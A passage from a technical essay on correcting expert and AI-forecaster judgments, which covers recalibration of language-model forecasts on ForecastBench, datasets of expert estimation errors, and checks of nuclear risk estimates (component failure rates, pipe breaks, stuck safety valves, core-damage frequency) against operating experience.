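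This corrected range is wider than the range of all 26 past outcomes, which ran from 12 to 823, so an analyst who ignored Expert 3 and used only those outcomes would have had a narrower range. Analysts should therefore compare a corrected forecast with one based only on past outcomes before using it.

Because the model stretches distances on the ordinary scale, it can also extend the lower end of the range below zero, which is impossible for a count. Clemen and Lichtendahl reassigned the probability below zero to zero itself, which produced a spike there. Stretching on the log scale would have avoided the problem.

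When an expert with no record gives a 90% range of 400 to 500 around a median of 450, the pooled version of the model widens the range to between 38 and 1,202.

Experts who expect their judgments to be corrected can offset the correction in advance. For this reason, the statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971 that correcting them leads onto an "escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl admitted that they had no strong counterargument, though they believed that most experts would rather be calibrated. The objection is weaker when the expert is a computer program, which gives the same forecasts whether or not someone rescales them afterwards.

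### Recalibrating AI forecasters

Developers of AI forecasting systems now routinely use the recalibration line. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several copies of a language model search the news and forecast independently. A supervising copy then examines their disagreements, and a final step recalibrates the result.

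The last step is necessary because the models give probabilities too close to 50%, perhaps 60% when 85% would be right. In one case, a model estimated a 98% chance that a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month, then lowered this to 97% to allow for unknowns. Alur and colleagues set a to 0 and c to the square root of 3, about 1.73, a value that two other researchers had proposed in 2022. This turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%.

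They tested the correction on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Correction | Brier score |
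|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Fixed c of 1.73 | 0.1076 |
| Line fitted to other questions from the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Line fitted to a different benchmark | 0.1104 |

The fixed correction reduced the score by 6%, a larger improvement than the system got from averaging ten forecasts instead of using one, which had reduced the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. In the last row, learning the correction from a different set of questions lost about half of the possible gain, and the analyst would have done better with a value taken from theory.

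Some of the apparent hedging may come from averaging. On the same questions, the median forecast of the superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, scored best with a c of 1.72. In Kahn's model, a group's combined forecast needs to be made more extreme when its members have different evidence, even if each member is calibrated. Leaks may also have contributed, because the questions concerned past events. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed information from after the forecast date. When the answer has leaked to a model, a more extreme forecast scores better, so leaks inflate the estimate of the best c.

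A correction that improves the Brier score can still harm a risk model. With a c of 1.73, a forecast of 1% becomes 0.035%. If 1% was right, the expected Brier score gets worse by only about 0.0001, which no benchmark of this size could detect. In a PRA, the same change would make the estimated accident frequency almost 30 times too low.

Language models don't always hedge. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88% in answers that were right 79% of the time, and that, like people, they were more overconfident on harder questions. These models would need a c below 1. Alur and colleagues suspect that hedging comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards the answers people prefer, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* mentions evidence that the same stage may increase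 overconfidence. Whatever the cause, an analyst can't apply a c learned from a model's factual answers to that model's forecasts.

### AI systems and the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on ordinary questions about future events. One of them, from Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

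Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in its reply *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally work together and make updates. The institute had acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round for the fall.

Good Judgment also suspected that the AI systems were largely copying the market prices supplied with some questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the scores of 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that demonstrably beat the price it had received, and neither did the superforecasters' median. The test is strict because it corrects for the forecasters who would beat the price by luck in 527 comparisons.

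The platform Metaculus provides fresh human forecasts through contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. In spring 2026, they trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer season, far too small to show that either side was better, though people still had the four highest individual scores.

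Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that both AI systems and humans remain weak at forecasting AI progress. The AI systems were also significantly worse at conditional forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional forecasts. Many nodes in a PRA are conditional probabilities, such as the chance that operators fail to open a bypass once a valve has stuck, so an AI system's record on ordinary questions can't show how to correct its estimates for these nodes.

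## How large expert errors are and whether correction helps

An analyst who has no track record for an expert or the expert's colleagues can use the errors of experts in general. Ali Mosleh and his doctoral students at the University of Maryland assembled two large collections of such errors. Shirazi gathered 1,922 estimates with known outcomes and tested whether correcting them made them more accurate. Mosleh and Feldman (2016), in *A Meta-Data Informed Comparison of Expert Judgment Reliability*, used 6,635 predictions to compare errors in probabilities with errors in physical quantities. Both collections draw on the Delft database of expert judgment studies, and the second also includes data from Shirazi's dissertation, so they can't independently confirm each other.

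### Shirazi's 28 cases

Shirazi flagged over 2,000 sources published since the 1930s, selected about 500 and grouped the estimates he found into 28 cases. The cases include benzene concentrations in homes, repair times for machinery, hog prices, hotel occupancy, population projections and the Delft studies. He also counted the output of forecasting models as expert opinion, because experts had helped build the models or had adjusted their results.

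Most of the errors were small. The median ratio of estimate to truth was 1.0, and only about 5% of the ratios were above 3. But many of the cases concern quantities with plenty of past data, such as next-day electricity demand, and experts should do better on these than on the failure rate of a valve that has never failed. Shirazi also gives little information about underestimates in the summary, describing 45% of the ratios as "close to one" and the rest as higher, although the smallest ratio was 0.0003.

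Shirazi tested a case-specific correction, which uses only the errors from one case, and a generic correction, which uses a single error distribution fitted to all 1,922 estimates. The case-specific correction brought 77% of estimates closer to the truth, on average. The generic correction improved 50% when he used the posterior mean as the corrected estimate and 52% when he used the median. (His closing chapter gives 57% instead of 50% for the mean.) Nudging each estimate up or down at random would also improve about half of them.

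The 77% figure is an unweighted average of the 28 cases' percentages. Most of those percentages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that many cases contributed only seven estimates. The figure for the Delft case, which combines many studies, is 63%.

A more serious problem is that Shirazi doesn't describe setting aside any estimates for testing. In three of the cases, including Delft, several experts estimated the same quantity, and the correction for one expert used the other experts' errors on that quantity. Calculating those errors requires the true value. In his worked example, Expert A gives 0.019, and the evidence for correcting Expert B is that A's estimate was 0.704 times the true value. An analyst could divide 0.019 by 0.704 to get the true value, 0.027, without consulting B.

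In the other 25 cases, the errors came from different quantities within the same case, and an analyst could have such errors in practice. But Shirazi doesn't mention leaving out the error of the estimate being corrected. If it was included, that error would supply a seventh of the evidence in a case with seven estimates. The 77% therefore measures how well the corrections fit known answers, and the success rate on new questions is probably lower.

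The generic correction had the same advantage, since it was also tested on data used to fit it, but it still did no better than chance. This seems to be partly because of a mistake in the correction formula. Shirazi fitted the ratios with a lognormal curve shifted 0.24 to the left, so the curve's median is 1.27 − 0.24, or 1.03, close to the median of the data. His formula uses 1.27 without subtracting the shift, so it lowers every estimate by about a fifth, although the experts had almost no overall bias to correct.

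A later chapter of the dissertation uses different generic values, with b at 1.2 instead of 1.27 and σ at 0.69 instead of 0.46. The change in σ raises the error factor for a single estimate from 2.1 to 3.1. Shirazi doesn't explain the difference.

### Five estimates from Delft

Shirazi illustrates the generic correction with five experts from a Delft study, who gave 0.019, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.035 for a quantity whose true value was 0.027. To correct one expert, he takes the geometric mean of the other four estimates and divides it by 1.27. He does not use the expert's own number. The table shows the figure after each step, with its error in brackets.

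| Expert's estimate | Geometric mean of the other four | The same mean divided by 1.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.019 (−30%) | 0.0289 (+7%) | 0.0228 (−16%) |
| 0.05 (+85%) | 0.0227 (−16%) | 0.0179 (−34%) |
| 0.02 (−26%) | 0.0286 (+6%) | 0.0225 (−17%) |
| 0.02 (−26%) | 0.0286 (+6%) | 0.0225 (−17%) |
| 0.035 (+30%) | 0.0248 (−8%) | 0.0195 (−28%) |

In every row, the plain geometric mean is nearer the truth than the bias-corrected figure in the last column, so averaging produced the whole gain and the correction reduced it. Shirazi counts all five rows as improvements because each corrected figure is nearer the truth than the expert's estimate. Measured as a ratio, however, the last row isn't an improvement, since the expert was too high by a factor of 1.30 and the corrected figure is too low by a factor of 1.38. The geometric mean of all five estimates is 0.0266, within 2% of the truth, and dividing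 it by 1.27 would make it 22% too low.

One example can't show how often this happens, but the generic test used the same method throughout. So the 50% and 52% already include any benefit from averaging, and the bias correction alone may have done harm.

Shirazi also tested panels of two to ten experts. With the case-specific correction, the share of improved estimates rose from 53% for two experts to 75% for seven, but this test used the true values in the same way as before. The result also depended on the order in which he entered the experts. The five Delft estimates gave a final figure of 0.039 in one order and 0.069 in another. A posterior that used all five estimates as evidence would be the same in any order.

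The panel tables are inconsistent for the generic correction. They list 682 improvements in 1,098 comparisons (62%) for the posterior median, but the percentages printed beside those counts average 50%, the figure Shirazi reports.

Forrester, whose earlier dissertation supplied data for both collections, called the results of a similar Bayesian correction "moderately effective". The corrected ranges were wide because the errors varied so much.

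### Probabilities and physical quantities

Mosleh and Feldman's collection has 1,788 records, each containing the known value of a quantity and one or more predictions of it. They sorted the records into physical quantities, such as lengths and times, and probabilistic ones, meaning probabilities of events and frequencies of occurrence. They also grouped the records into themes, such as dams or information security, and gave every theme the same total weight. Otherwise, the crop yield theme, with over 700 records, would have dominated the results.

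| | Physical quantities | Probabilities and frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Truth as a multiple of the estimate, 80% of cases | 0.34 to 3.5 | 0.08 to 7 |
| Truth as a multiple of the estimate, 90% of cases | 0.17 to 9.8 | 0.02 to 36 |
| Wrong by a factor of 2 or more | 31% | nearly 50% |
| Wrong by a factor of 10 or more | 8% | about 20% |
| Wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more | 1% | 2% |

Feldman's (2016) dissertation on the same data, *A Meta-Data Informed Expert Judgment Aggregation and Calibration Technique*, puts the lower limits for probabilities slightly higher, at 0.098 and 0.025.

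If an engineer with no track record puts a pump's failure rate at 0.001 per demand, the 90% range runs from 0.00002 to 0.036. In the earlier example, an engineer with 20 known outcomes had a range of 0.0007 to 0.0079 for the same estimate. The earlier pump calculations mostly assumed a σ of 1, which is reasonable for physical quantities but too small for probabilities. If the errors in probabilities were lognormal, the 80% range would imply a σ of 1.7 and the 90% range a σ of 2.3.

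These two values disagree because the errors have longer tails than a lognormal distribution. Feldman also described the errors as a mixture of two distributions. In the fit for probabilities, 54% of the estimates have a σ of 0.43, so nine in ten of them fall within a factor of 2 of the truth. The other 46% have a σ of 3.4 and may be wrong by a factor of 250. This fit exaggerates the tails somewhat, since it puts the upper 90% limit at 64 times the estimate instead of 36. Still, it suggests that a typical error factor describes few estimates well, because many are quite good and many others are nearly worthless.

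The errors had no strong overall direction. Experts overestimated probabilities by a factor of ten or more in 11% of cases and underestimated them by that much in 8%. Data on experts in general can therefore give an analyst a starting value for σ, but not a bias factor for correcting an expert whose track record is unknown.

Mosleh and Feldman checked whether probabilities are harder to estimate simply because they are small numbers. They compared errors in probabilities with errors in the physical quantities whose true values were below 1, and errors of a factor of ten were still nearly twice as common for probabilities. The difference between the two distributions was statistically significant. But the test treated 822 and 261 distinct error ratios as independent observations, and the evidence is weaker than the result suggests because many of the ratios came from experts answering the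 same question.

### Small true values and small estimates

Mosleh and Feldman also found that experts tend to overestimate very small probabilities. When the true value was 1 in 100,000, estimates were wrong by at least a factor of two about 90% of the time, and overestimates were at least twice as common as underestimates. When the true value was 1 in 10, overestimates and underestimates by a factor of two were about equally common, but underestimates by a factor of five were more common than overestimates of that size.

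The finding doesn't imply that an expert's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is probably too high and should be lowered. It concerns events whose true probability is very small, and an analyst knows only that the estimate is very small.

Suppose an engineer has estimated the failure rates of 100 valves. Ten valves have a true rate of 1 in 100,000 and the other 90 have a true rate of 1 in 1,000.

| True rate | She states 1 in 100,000 | She states 1 in 1,000 |
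|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 valves | 6 valves |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 valves | 84 valves |

In the first row, the engineer overestimated the failure rates of six of the ten safest valves by a factor of 100 and underestimated none, which matches Mosleh and Feldman's pattern. But in the first column, six of the ten valves she called very safe fail 100 times as often as she said, so the analyst should raise her estimate when she says 1 in 100,000.

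The size of the correction also depends on the mix of valves. If half of them had the lower rate and her habits stayed the same, only about one in seven of her "1 in 100,000" estimates would be too low. The analyst needs a prior for the true values to get from errors at a given true value to errors at a given estimate. The mix of true values in the collection would be a poor prior, because half of its probabilities, by weight, are 0.1 or higher.

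The ranges of 0.08 to 7 and 0.02 to 36 start from the estimate, but they average over estimates of every size. Errors were larger for rarer events, so the right range for a stated risk of 1 in 100,000 may be wider and may also be lopsided.

### Nine themes and 67 records

The figures for probabilities are based on 529 predictions in nine themes, from only 67 of the 1,788 records. All but one of the 67 come from Delft. The themes include aviation, dams, ladders, space flight and volcanoes, but not equipment failures in nuclear plants. The one record from Maryland, which has 13 predictions, is its own theme, "UMD Campus". Because every theme counts equally, this one record has a ninth of the total weight.

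Equal weighting prevents the largest theme from dominating, but a single theme can still strongly affect either end of the 90% range, because the range leaves out only 5% of the weight at each end, less than half of one theme. Feldman identified six predictions that were more than 10,000 times too low. Five came from the space flight theme, where the experts may have interpreted the questions differently. Treating these answers as misunderstandings would give an upper limit below 36.

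Feldman also excluded one probability record from the start because all four of its predictions were too high by a factor of about 10¹¹. This exclusion may have been sensible, but it makes large overestimates look rarer than they were in the source data.

Data on very small probabilities are even scarcer. The lowest true value in the collection is the probability that an aircraft overruns the runway on takeoff, 6.5 × 10⁻⁸. Four experts gave estimates ranging from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.01. Mosleh and Feldman advise ignoring the results for very small probabilities.

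The collection also includes only quantities whose true values became known, so very rare events seldom appear in it. More records could narrow the ranges for ordinary probabilities. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) count 49 expert judgment studies since 2006.

### Corrected estimates and corrected ranges

Feldman compared ways of combining several experts' estimates and scored each by its average error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. For probabilities, the experts' median had the lowest average, 14. A Bayesian method whose likelihood Feldman fitted to the collection averaged 26, the geometric mean 31 and the arithmetic mean 327. A few very bad estimates largely determine these averages. When Feldman dropped each method's worst record, the Bayesian method scored 7.2 and the median 7.6. If nearly half of all estimates are as unreliable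 as the mixture suggests, the median should do well, because one extreme estimate barely changes it.

The Bayesian method produced better ranges. Across the eight Delft themes with probabilities, its 90% ranges contained the truth 93% of the time on average, compared with 85% for ranges that Feldman fitted around the plain median. The Bayesian ranges were also much wider, typically extending a factor of 9.3 to each side, while the median-based ranges extended a factor of 5.0. Feldman fitted both methods to the same records used to score them. For physical quantities, the Bayesian ranges were at first too wide, containing the truth about 97% of the time, so Feldman multiplied their spread by 0.3 to bring this down to roughly 90%.

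*Decoupled Copula Models*, a thesis by Save (2025), tested correction on 47 expert judgment studies by leaving out one question at a time. The model learned from the remaining questions whether each expert tended to give values too high or too low, or ranges too narrow or too wide, and then corrected the answer to the omitted question. The resulting distributions were better calibrated than those from established methods, while their point estimates were about as accurate. Save attributes the gains to correcting bias, since modeling the dependence between experts added little.

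This result is better evidence for case-specific correction than Shirazi's 77%, because the correction did not use the answer to the omitted question. It is also consistent with Feldman's finding that Bayesian methods improve the ranges more than the central estimates. But the omitted question came from the same study as the others, so the test can't measure transfer error.

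## Nuclear estimates compared with later operating experience

Reactors have run for decades since the first risk studies, so analysts can compare some of the experts' estimates with the operating records of pumps, diesel generators and whole plants. The estimated component failure rates look reasonable when compared with plant data from the same period, but the experts based them partly on those data. Pipe breaks and stuck safety valves are too rare for analysts to check the estimates well. Whether the core damage estimates look accurate depends largely on how analysts count three accidents.

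### What a fair comparison needs

Tomic (1988) compiled about 1,000 failure records from 21 sources for the International Atomic Energy Agency in *Component Reliability Data for Use in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* and explained why the sources disagree. The first reason he gave was that they draw component boundaries differently. They differ, for example, on whether a diesel generator includes its lubricating oil and whether a pump includes its circuit breaker. Tomic warned that such choices can change a failure rate by orders of magnitude.

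The sources also described failure in more than 100 ways. IEEE Standard 500, a collection of failure rates for nuclear plant equipment, gives an "all modes" figure that combines complete failures, degraded performance and early signs of trouble. If an analyst compares that figure with a count of complete failures alone, the experts will appear to have overstated the rate even if their estimates were correct.

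Standby equipment is also hard to assess because it can fail unnoticed between tests. If a component has a constant failure rate λ and operators test it every T hours, the average probability that it is in a failed state is about λT/2. A pump with a λ of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour has a failure probability of 0.001 per demand if tests are monthly and 0.013 if they are yearly. Tests also tend to last about an hour, but analysts apply the results to accidents in which a pump must run much longer, perhaps in heat or steam.

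Plant records are also incomplete. Incident reports leave out failures that had no effect on safety, which makes components look more reliable than they are. Few plants record how often a component had to start, so analysts estimate that number from the test schedule.

Equipment also improves. Suppose plants halve a pump's failure rate between 1975 and 2000. An expert whose estimate was exactly right in 1975 will appear to have a bias factor b of 2 when compared with the later rate. In general, the apparent bias factor is the true one multiplied by the old failure rate and divided by the new one, and a single comparison can't separate the expert's error from the change in equipment. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) current industry averages are therefore a good basis for deciding whether to keep using the 1975 estimates, but a poor test of how accurate the experts were at the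 time. The NRC based its averages mostly on data from 1998 to 2002, and Idaho National Laboratory updated them in 2020.

Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, estimated failure rates for five kinds of component from 1998–2000 data, then checked them against failures at the same plants from 2001 to 2015. The data ruled out a single rate for all plants, so even a well-measured industry average is wrong for some of them. The average still predicted a plant's later rate better, overall, than the plant's own three-year record did.

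The best method pulled each plant's estimate towards those of the other plants, much like the partial pooling of experts' records. It reduced the total error, but for motor-driven pumps it made the estimate worse at 33 of 99 plants. The estimates came from data, not from experts, but the same design is right for testing experts because it fixes each estimate before the outcomes occur, so they cannot influence it.

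### Component failure rates in the Reactor Safety Study

The failure rates behind the Reactor Safety Study come from analysts' judgments about existing records, not from a test of that kind. According to NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the study's analysts gathered values from military, space, industrial and nuclear records, judged how much weight each deserved, and chose a range to cover about 90% of them. They rounded the ends of each range to 1 or 3 times a power of ten. These judgments are a form of expert opinion, but they rely more on data than an engineer's unaided guess does.

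The analysts also counted the failures reported during 1972 at the 17 American reactors that were in service all year. The table compares the study's medians with rates calculated from those counts. For everything except instruments, the calculation assumes 12 tests per component per year, as the study did.

| Component and failure | Study's median | Failures in 1972 | Rate in 1972 | Ratio | Log error |
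|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump fails to start | 1 × 10⁻³ per demand | 24 | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 0.43 | −0.86 |
| Control rod fails to insert | 1 × 10⁻⁴ per demand | 6 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.34 | −1.08 |
| Diesel generator fails to start | 3 × 10⁻² per demand | 21 | 3.4 × 10⁻² | 0.87 | −0.13 |
| Motor-operated valve fails to operate | 1 × 10⁻³ per demand | 102 (all valves) | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.45 | −0.79 |
| Instrument fails to operate | 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 50 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.98 | −0.02 |

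All five observed rates fall inside the study's 90% ranges, though the rate for control rods only just does. This is weak support for the ranges, because the analysts had used the 1972 experience to set and check them. The table also contains no outcomes from after 1975, so it shows how well the study summarized the experience of its time but not how well it predicted later experience.

The ratios depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The study's list of diesel incidents includes overheated engines, voltage trouble and false trips, and describes only nine incidents as failures to start. Counting nine failures instead of 21 lowers the observed rate to 1.5 × 10⁻². The study's median is then twice the observed rate, rather than slightly below it.

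The problem is more extreme for pipes. The 11 pipe failures of 1972 work out to 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ per foot per hour. For a section of pipe 10 to 100 feet long, that is 21 to 210 times the study's median for small pipes. But the study's figure covers only ruptures and blockages, while plants also reported cracks, so the ratio alone doesn't show that the experts were far too optimistic.

The study's estimates weren't all optimistic. Its median failure rate for a diesel that has started and must keep running under emergency load was 3 × 10⁻³ per hour, three times the highest rate in its industrial sources.

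### IEEE 500, narrow ranges and borrowed numbers

The 1977 edition of IEEE Standard 500 would be a better test of expert opinion than the 1984 edition because, as Tomic notes, opinion supplied most of the 1977 contents. About 80% of the 1984 edition's data came from statistics, and some entries came straight from the 1977 edition. The more than 200 experts who contributed to the 1984 edition were told to estimate only where they had no statistics. Checking its figures against plant records would mostly mean comparing plant records with other plant records, so the component table has no row for IEEE 500.

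Tomic wrote that expert opinion had several times agreed very well with operating data. He also reported that the risk study for the Limerick plant had compared three sets of failure rates: the Reactor Safety Study's, General Electric's, and a set derived from plants' incident reports. Many of the values were similar. This is closer to an outside check than the 1972 table is, but nobody can calculate b from a qualitative verdict like "generally good agreement".

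Many later sources borrowed from the Reactor Safety Study, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that its estimates were accurate. Some used its values as priors and updated them with a few years of plant data. If the data were sparse, the method itself kept the updated rate close to the original.

The ranges were less accurate than the medians. Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study concluded that several were too narrow. To correct for this overconfidence, analysts studying risk at the Zion plant kept the published limits but treated them as the 20th and 80th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th, which leaves a 40% chance that the true value lies outside them. For a lognormal distribution, this change raises an error factor of 3 to 8.6 and the standard deviation of the logarithm, s, from 0.67 to 1.3. The mean, which equals the median times e^(s²/2), rises from 1.25 to 2.3 times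 the median. This increases the average failure rate by nearly 90%, although the median stays the same.

Ali Mosleh, Vicki Bier and George Apostolakis critically reviewed practice across the whole field in 1988. The related report *Methods for the elicitation and use of expert opinion in risk assessment* used five case studies: component failure and maintenance data, earthquake hazard rates, the behavior of containment buildings in an accident, human error rates, and studies of near misses. It reached mixed conclusions, as noted earlier. The cases differ greatly in how much analysts can learn from experience. Pumps fail often enough for an analyst to score the person who estimated the rate. There are almost no recorded outcomes for containment buildings under accident pressure, so a poor elicitation may never be noticed, and the review's complaint about relying on common sense matters most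 there.

### Pipe breaks

Few large pipe breaks have occurred to compare with estimates, either. American rules required emergency cooling systems to cope with a complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered basing the requirement on a smaller break if larger ones were rare enough, so it needed estimates of how often breaks of different sizes would occur. The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008) obtained these estimates from a panel of experts.

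The panel covered six break sizes and three lengths of plant operation for both main types of American reactor. Before giving estimates, its members received training, plant data and base cases that had already been worked out. Some of these cases used operating experience, and others used fracture mechanics to calculate how cracks grow. Each member then assessed the factors that contribute to breaks and the uncertainty in each factor. The project team turned each member's answers into a frequency distribution and combined the distributions into a group estimate.

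The members agreed much more on the technical issues than on the numbers, so the method of combining their estimates mattered more than any other choice the team tested. Suppose five experts give frequencies of 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ per year. Their geometric mean is 10⁻⁵, but their arithmetic mean is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, 22 times higher, because the highest estimate makes up nine-tenths of the total. In the study, arithmetic averaging also gave significantly higher means and 95th percentiles, while the geometric means stayed close to the medians of the members' estimates.

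The team also examined what would happen if the members had been overconfident, and its summary results use corrected error factors. As in the Zion study, widening the ranges raises the means, but it can't correct the medians if every one of them is too low.

The report found the geometric-mean results generally consistent with operating experience and with earlier estimates, apart from increases it attributed to known problems with aging materials. The panel had studied the operating experience beforehand, which partly explains the agreement. That experience also provides evidence mainly about small leaks. Estimates for large breaks still depend on calculation and judgment to extrapolate from leaks to ruptures.

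Operating experience since 2008 adds little evidence. The American fleet has accumulated roughly 1,700 reactor-years in that time. The probability that no pipe of the size in question would break over that period is 98% at the invented panel's lower average of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year and 69% at its higher average of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Even if none has broken, the record favors the lower average by only 1.4 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 14,000 reactor-years without a break, or some 140 years of American operation.

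The NRC team did not recommend a single set of frequencies for all uses, and NRC staff considered the full spread of results when they chose a proposed break size. That was sensible, because the evidence did not show which average to use.

### Safety valves that stick open

A pressurizer safety valve opens to relieve pressure in the reactor's cooling system and must then close again. If it sticks open, the plant loses cooling water. In *Probability of Safety Valve Failure-to-Reseat Following Steam and Liquid Relief* (2004), EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, set out to replace two older estimates of the probability that a valve sticks open. Most risk studies used 0.0048 for a valve that had released only steam and 0.1 for one that had released water. The 0.1 estimate was someone's judgment after a review of data, and EPRI could not find its documentation.

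Five experts, three from EPRI and two from the utility Duke Energy, estimated how many valves would stick in 1,000 hypothetical tests. For a first release of steam through a short inlet pipe, their best estimates were 0.6, 1, 3, 3 and 7. The average gives a probability of 0.0029, a little below the older value. For water, the average probability was 0.01 when the water was near boiling and 0.2 when it was more than 200°F below boiling. The older value of 0.1 was ten times the panel's average for near-boiling water and half its average for the cooler water.

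The experts seem to have agreed less closely than EPRI reported when it described their agreement as excellent, with few exceptions. In the steam case, one expert's range was 0.4 to 1.4 failures per 1,000 and another's was 2 to 12, so the two didn't overlap. In the case where the steam first had to push hot water out of a bend in the inlet pipe, the highest best estimate was 70 times the lowest.

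EPRI got a range for the panel by averaging the experts' low values and, separately, their high values, which gave 0.00078 to 0.0081 in the first case. The best estimate of one of the five experts falls below that range. A range meant to hold 90% of the probability should leave more room for the possibility that this dissenting expert is right.

The experts had also seen the test results before they answered. In those tests, correctly adjusted valves had always closed again after releasing steam, but there were too few tests to establish a failure rate. EPRI acknowledged that experts hesitate to give estimates that differ much from evidence they have been shown, even when that evidence is limited. Close agreement with the tests is therefore weak evidence that the experts were accurate.

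An independent check would need many more releases. An analyst would need more than 500 first releases of steam without a stuck valve to favor 0.0029 by 20 to 1 over a probability three times as high. Earlier failure data can't substitute for these observations. The Reactor Safety Study's median for relief valves, 1 × 10⁻⁵, is the chance that a valve fails to *open*, not that it sticks open after releasing steam. The ratio of almost 300 between 0.0029 and that median is therefore not evidence of an error in either number.

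### Core damage and the accident count

Whole plants provide fewer outcomes for checking estimates than pumps do, but those outcomes are much more public. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, critics divided the number of major accidents by the years that the world's reactors had operated, and got frequencies well above those in PRAs. They also complained that no PRA had predicted the accident. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues responded for the NRC in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016). George Apostolakis, a co-author of the 1979 core-melt study who had become an NRC commissioner, started the project because he was concerned that the accident count was too simple. Because the response came from within the profession being criticized, the arithmetic is worth redoing.

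By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, including about 3,700 in the United States. The major accidents usually listed are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima, where three reactor cores melted. The table compares these counts with the Reactor Safety Study's mean of 9 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year. Its ranges use a vague prior with the weight of half an event.

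| What is counted | Events | Rate per reactor-year | 90% range | Chance of at least this many if the study's mean is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 15% |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 to 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 to 11 × 10⁻⁴ | 28% |

The rate in every row is 2 to 4 times the study's mean. But only the second row makes the study look clearly wrong, and it counts the three Fukushima reactors as independent events although one tsunami disabled them all. Counting each reactor makes sense for someone living near a site with several, but it overstates the evidence against a frequency that assumes reactors fail independently.

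Calculating the rate just after an accident also pushed the critics' figure up. If counting stops at the nth accident, after T reactor-years, n/T overestimates the rate on average, and (n − 1)/T is the unbiased estimate. For three accidents, the unbiased estimate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, close to the study's mean. The dozen years after Fukushima added roughly 5,000 reactor-years without another such accident, which lowers the simple rate, n/T, to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

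Defenders of PRA can add that the worldwide count mixes designs, regulators and decades. The Reactor Safety Study covered American light-water reactors, and Chernobyl was a different type. Plants also changed after each accident, so old accidents may overstate the present risk. A regulator also can't use a worldwide average to identify which plant needs a better backup pump, which is much of what the NRC wants from a PRA.

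The critics can reasonably reply that the models leave out some accident sequences, which can only lower a PRA's total. In response to a threat against a plant during a strike, an appendix to the Reactor Safety Study notes that sabotage was not an explicit part of the study, and better pump data would not correct that omission.

Accurate estimates for each node can also produce a bad total when failures share a cause. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, each with a failure probability of 0.001. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million demands. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The study classed about 10% of the 1972 failures as having a common cause. In one case, the same person had calibrated all four sensors for low water level, and all four were out of adjustment.

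The study treated a total loss of power as an important part of its analysis, which weakens the complaint that PRA had missed the Fukushima scenario. It cited an early incident at San Onofre in California, where the plant lost outside power and, about 45 minutes later, a fault in one diesel's voltage regulator stopped both emergency diesels for about a minute. PRA therefore covered this kind of accident from the start, but a plant's PRA could still miss the flood that would cause it or greatly underestimate the flood's frequency.

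The worldwide accident record suggests that the Reactor Safety Study's mean was too low by about a factor of two, with wide uncertainty. The American record is compatible with the study. The 1979 Bayesian correction, with a mean of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, comes closer than the original to the count of three accidents. This is weak evidence, since one accident more or fewer would change the worldwide rate by a third.

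### Bias and dispersion from the component table

The five log errors in the component table average −0.58, which gives a b of 0.56, and their σ is 0.47. With only five errors, the 90% range is 0.36 to 0.88 for b and 0.3 to 1.1 for σ. The earlier updating algorithm, with the same prior as in the example of the engineer's five failure rates, gives a b of 0.62 and an error factor of 4.5 for the next component.

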